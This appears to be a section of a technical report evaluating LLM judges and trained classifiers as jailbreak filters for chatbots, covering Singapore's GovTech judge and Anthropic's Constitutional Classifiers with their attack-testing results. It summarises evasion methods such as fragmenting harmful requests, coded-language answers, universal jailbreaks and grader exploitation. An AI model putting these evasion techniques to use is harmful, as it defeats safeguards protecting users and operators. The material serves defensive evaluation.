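Using different kinds of filter forces the attacker to find a prompt that gets past all of them. In the earlier example of two filters with independent errors, only 4% of attacks got past both, but an attacker who can keep trying new prompts will succeed with about one in 25. Fifty independent attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success. Different kinds of filter therefore work best together with limits on how many prompts an attacker can try.

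### What a convincing test would include

No Jev experiment described so far combines an attacker who adapts to the filter with a chatbot that could give a harmful answer. A convincing test of Jev or any other reused judge would need the following:

- **The complete system.** The judge should receive only what it would have in live use, which excludes the clean request. An attack should count as successful only if a useful answer to that request reaches the user.
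- **Separate grading.** People should check the successes, or at least a large sample of them. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can exploit automated graders just as they exploit filters. *SoK* proposes separate measures for attacks, defences and judges, and a reused judge needs testing both as a judge and as a defence.
- **Stated levels of knowledge.** Researchers should report results with a block or allow signal, with scores and with a copy of the filter. For a judge that anyone can download, the last of these is the realistic case.
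- **An attack with the right aim.** It should look for harmful answers that the judge scores as harmless. Researchers should also show that the attack works against a weaker filter, so that a failure against the judge means something.
- **Success by number of attempts.** A curve from one attempt to many, reported for each request, is more useful than a single average. Researchers should run the test both with and without the operator's limits on attempts and accounts.
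- **A fixed false positive rate.** Researchers should set the threshold on ordinary messages before the attack begins and keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues compared filters at an equal refusal rate of 15% on harmless requests, which they call impractically high, so a test for live use would need a much lower one.
- **Useful comparisons.** The same attackers should face the chatbot alone and the chatbot with an ordinary guard model at the same false positive rate. Otherwise the test cannot show whether the judge adds anything.
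- **Outside attackers.** Skilled people who did not build the filter should have its full description, enough time and a reward for breaking it. The developers should publish the failed attempts as well as the successes, so that others can tell how hard the attackers tried.

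## Judges and classifiers in deployed systems

Some operators already screen live messages with judges or classifiers trained for this task. Singapore's government has published a test of the judge it uses, and Anthropic has described several versions of its classifiers, including their drawbacks and failures.

### A prompted judge in Singapore

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, runs a prompted judge as an input filter for public-service chatbots. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, report that the version in use is Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model from Google, with detailed instructions and no extra training. The judge reads the whole conversation and works through four steps:

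1. It sets aside any fictional, academic or technical framing to find the underlying request.
2. It puts the request in a category, such as a routine instruction, a general overview or a detailed method for causing harm, and rates the possible harm.
3. It criticises its own draft verdict, for example by considering whether a flagged message is only an ordinary instruction in forceful language.
4. It gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which a program converts to one of six scores between 0 and 1.

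The first step amounts to estimating the clean request.

The test set has 929 prompts. Le and colleagues picked 770 harmless ones by hand from real chatbot traffic, including complicated instructions that resemble attacks. The other 159 are attacks developed against the public-service chatbots using PAIR, with GPT-4o rewriting the prompts. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall (the share of attacks caught). Gpt-oss-safeguard is an open guard model from OpenAI.

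| Filter | Attacks missed (of 159) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 770) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (in use) | 21 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Judge on Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 37 | 2.0 |
| Judge on GPT-5.1 | 34 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Gpt-oss-safeguard | 42 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Prompt Guard | 134 | 37 | 0.04 |

The judge in use missed 13% of the attacks and blocked 3.9% of the harmless prompts. Prompt Guard blocked slightly more harmless prompts and missed six times as many attacks, so the judge is clearly the better filter on this set. The judge in use also caught more attacks than gpt-oss-safeguard but blocked twice as many harmless prompts, so that comparison is less clear. With GPT-5.1, the judge caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts than gpt-oss-safeguard, but took about eight times as long.

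One comparison in the paper looks unreliable. The published figures imply that Amazon's guardrail service blocked 767 of the 770 harmless prompts while missing 100 of the 159 attacks. That is far worse than blocking at random, so an error in the set-up seems likely.

The same language models all had lower F1 scores when Le and colleagues ran them with the jailbreak prompt from OpenAI's Guardrails framework, which asks for a verdict without the intermediate steps. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning did not improve F1 for any of them.

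Combining several judges helped only a little. The best single judge had an F1 of 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best trio 0.901, and every group of four did worse than the best trio within it. On a set of this size, the gain from one judge to three amounts to roughly seven fewer mistakes. The judges run in parallel, so the user waits for the slowest, which takes nearly six seconds in the best trio. Le and colleagues suggest using the best pair to label data offline.

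All these figures come from the test set, not the live service. The 3.9% may be higher than the rate on ordinary messages, because some of the harmless prompts were designed to be mistaken for harmful ones. The 13% may be lower than an adaptive attacker would achieve, because PAIR was used to get answers from the chatbots, not to mislead the judge. An attacker may be able to do both at once. A security company has reported that attackers could mislead both the judge in OpenAI's Guardrails framework and the model it protected.

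### Fine-tuned judges and Jev

In an earlier project, *Refining Input Guardrails*, Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) tried to improve judges by training four open models on just 400 prompts, half of them malicious, with examples of good and bad explanations. They then tested the models on about 6,800 more prompts.

Their best judge, based on Llama 3 8B, caught 93.3% of the malicious prompts and blocked 0.8% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 2 caught 54.2% and blocked 2.2%, even after the researchers added a category to its policy to suit the test. On the jailbreaks alone, an early version of Prompt Guard caught 98.2%, but also blocked 99.8% of the harmless prompts.

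Training also reduced how often the Llama 3 model got the output format wrong, from 16.8% of the time to 0.3%. This matters in a filter because software has to be able to read the verdict.

The error rates are probably optimistic. A language model wrote the harmless prompts as everyday questions that differed clearly from the attacks, with none of the traps in the Singapore test. The malicious prompts for training and testing came from the same public collections, so the results show little about new kinds of attack.

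Operators can now buy Jev for the same job, and Agentgateway already has an official Jev guardrail, though one edited jailbreak got past it. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and speed. Red Hat sells guardrail software, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the field has no common standard for evaluating such models, which also makes it hard to compare results from different outside evaluations.

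### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic instead trained filters for a narrow set of harms, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. These are the most worrying kind for weapons, because a non-expert would need many correct answers in a row to make one.

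The training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describes forbidden and permitted content. A language model without safety training writes prompts and responses for each category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add ordinary harmless prompts from contractors, then train one classifier on prompts and another on responses.

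The output classifier gives a new score after each token, so the user can read the response as the chatbot writes it. If $s_t$ is the estimated probability, after token $t$, that the full response will be harmful, the system stops at the first token where

$$s_t > \tau$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.6 and successive scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the system stops at the third token. By then, the user may already have seen something harmful. In a simulation with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, this happened in 1.17% of them.

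#### Outside testing

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

The result is impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that much harmless traffic makes attacks much easier to stop, but it also makes the filter impractical to deploy.

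The researchers then built a more practical version with more rules about harmless content, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. In automated tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of simulated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

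The classifiers affect some users more than the average refusal rate indicates. They blocked an extra 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, and wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

A public demonstration followed in February 2025, in which participants tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

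The demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers.

Some failures came from the surrounding software. During the prototype test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error. Testing a judge on saved responses would not reveal this kind of fault. In the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

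#### Trained and prompted classifiers compared

Sharma and colleagues also tried three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as filters. One had only instructions, one reasoned before giving its verdict, and one had 32 labelled examples. The trained classifiers used a smaller model and cost less than any of the three, yet they stopped more attacks and refused less ordinary traffic.

This is the most direct evidence here that training for the task is worthwhile. It is limited because Anthropic designed both sides of the comparison, and the trained classifiers had learned from disguises similar to some in the test, though the test also included new kinds.

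Classifiers built on a model without safety training did better than those built on the safety-trained version. The researchers suggest that safety training gives a model a broad idea of harm, which conflicts with the narrower rules the classifier has to learn.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. One splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a harmless text. The other makes the chatbot answer in coded language, which looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the response.

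These attacks also make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49.0% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers.

The first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. A classifier that needed less compute was then added to screen the traffic first, so the exchange classifier read only about 10% of it.

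The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal activity. Because the chatbot computes this activity anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores (before conversion to probabilities):

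$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the separate classifier worked better together than either did alone on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks. Their errors were less alike than those of two separate classifiers, which may be why combining them helped more than combining the Singapore judges, which were all language models following the same instructions.

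The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
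| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are the best-supported result. In 2025, the first design added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot. If that figure still holds, the last design would add less than 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design and found one high-risk jailbreak and no universal one. If attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the first design's measured rate of 0.019 per thousand. The designs also protected different chatbots, and the rewards and questions changed between tests.

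The refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but most of that improvement came before the new design. The separate classifiers in this comparison already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

### Steps that a reused judge skips

Most of Anthropic's work went into steps that an operator leaves out by installing an existing judge.

| Step | Constitutional Classifiers | Typical reused judge |
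|---|---|---|
| Defining harm | Rules for harmful and harmless content | A question written to grade jailbreaks |
| Training | Disguised attacks and ordinary messages | None for the live task |
| Setting the threshold | Limits on refusals of ordinary messages | Often the default |
| Checking responses | While the chatbot writes | After it finishes |
| Testing | Paid outsiders attack the complete system | Saved responses or fixed attacks |
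| Repair | New rules and retraining | New wording or a new threshold |

Leaving out the training examples based on the rules for harmless content made the classifiers much worse at catching attacks. This is probably because a classifier that is bad at recognising harmless chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking it, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

Tuning the threshold is the easiest step to restore. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Husain and Saha (2026) report in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that some users of models like Jev keep the default threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task.

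Reusing a model in a new role sometimes works. Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier as an exchange classifier with no extra training. But that model had already learned the same rules from disguised attacks, so the change was much smaller than turning a research judge into a filter. The Singapore judge falls between these two cases. Its instructions describe harmless requests in detail, and GovTech tested it on real messages, but no one trained it for the task.

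### What live traffic can show

Live traffic is the best source of information about false positives. If a filter flags a share $r$ of all messages, and a share $\pi$ of messages are harmful, then its false positive rate $f$ satisfies

$$f \le \frac{r}{1-\pi}$$

because the false alarms can't outnumber the flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", in which a filter scores messages without blocking them. It flagged 0.05%. As long as harmful messages are rare, its false positive rate on that traffic was therefore at most about 0.05%, and nobody had to label a single message to establish this. Most flags could still be wrong: with the earlier figure of 100 harmful requests in a million, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be false alarms.

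This rate applies to that filter and those users. A filter for weapons questions covers little of what people ask, so one that covers every kind of harm would probably flag more. A filter would also raise more false alarms on a chatbot for chemistry students than on a general one.

In traffic records from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that an average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input, including earlier messages, and 600 of output. At Jev's listed price, reading a million exchanges of that length once each would cost about $840, which many operators can afford. A probe costs even less, but it requires access to the chatbot's internal activity. Operators who rent a chatbot from another company usually lack that access and have to pay for a separate filter.

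The Singapore judge also delays the response by about a second and a half if the chatbot waits for its verdict, while a classifier that scores each token can check the response as it appears.

Live traffic is a poor guide to missed attacks. A filter's log lists what it blocked, and a successful jailbreak appears there as one more permitted conversation. An operator learns of it only if another check, a user or the attacker reveals it. If each breach has a probability $d$ of coming to light, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ breaches leave no record is

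$$(1-d)^n$$

An operator with a 2% chance of noticing each of 50 breaches has a 36% chance of recording none. Few recorded breaches may also mean that few skilled people have tried to breach the system, or that those who succeeded did not report it.

Anthropic's own tests show that an absence of successful jailbreaks can be misleading. If the public demonstration had ended after five days, no participant would have succeeded. Paid testers of the two-stage system without a probe found no jailbreak that produced detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and considerable effort.
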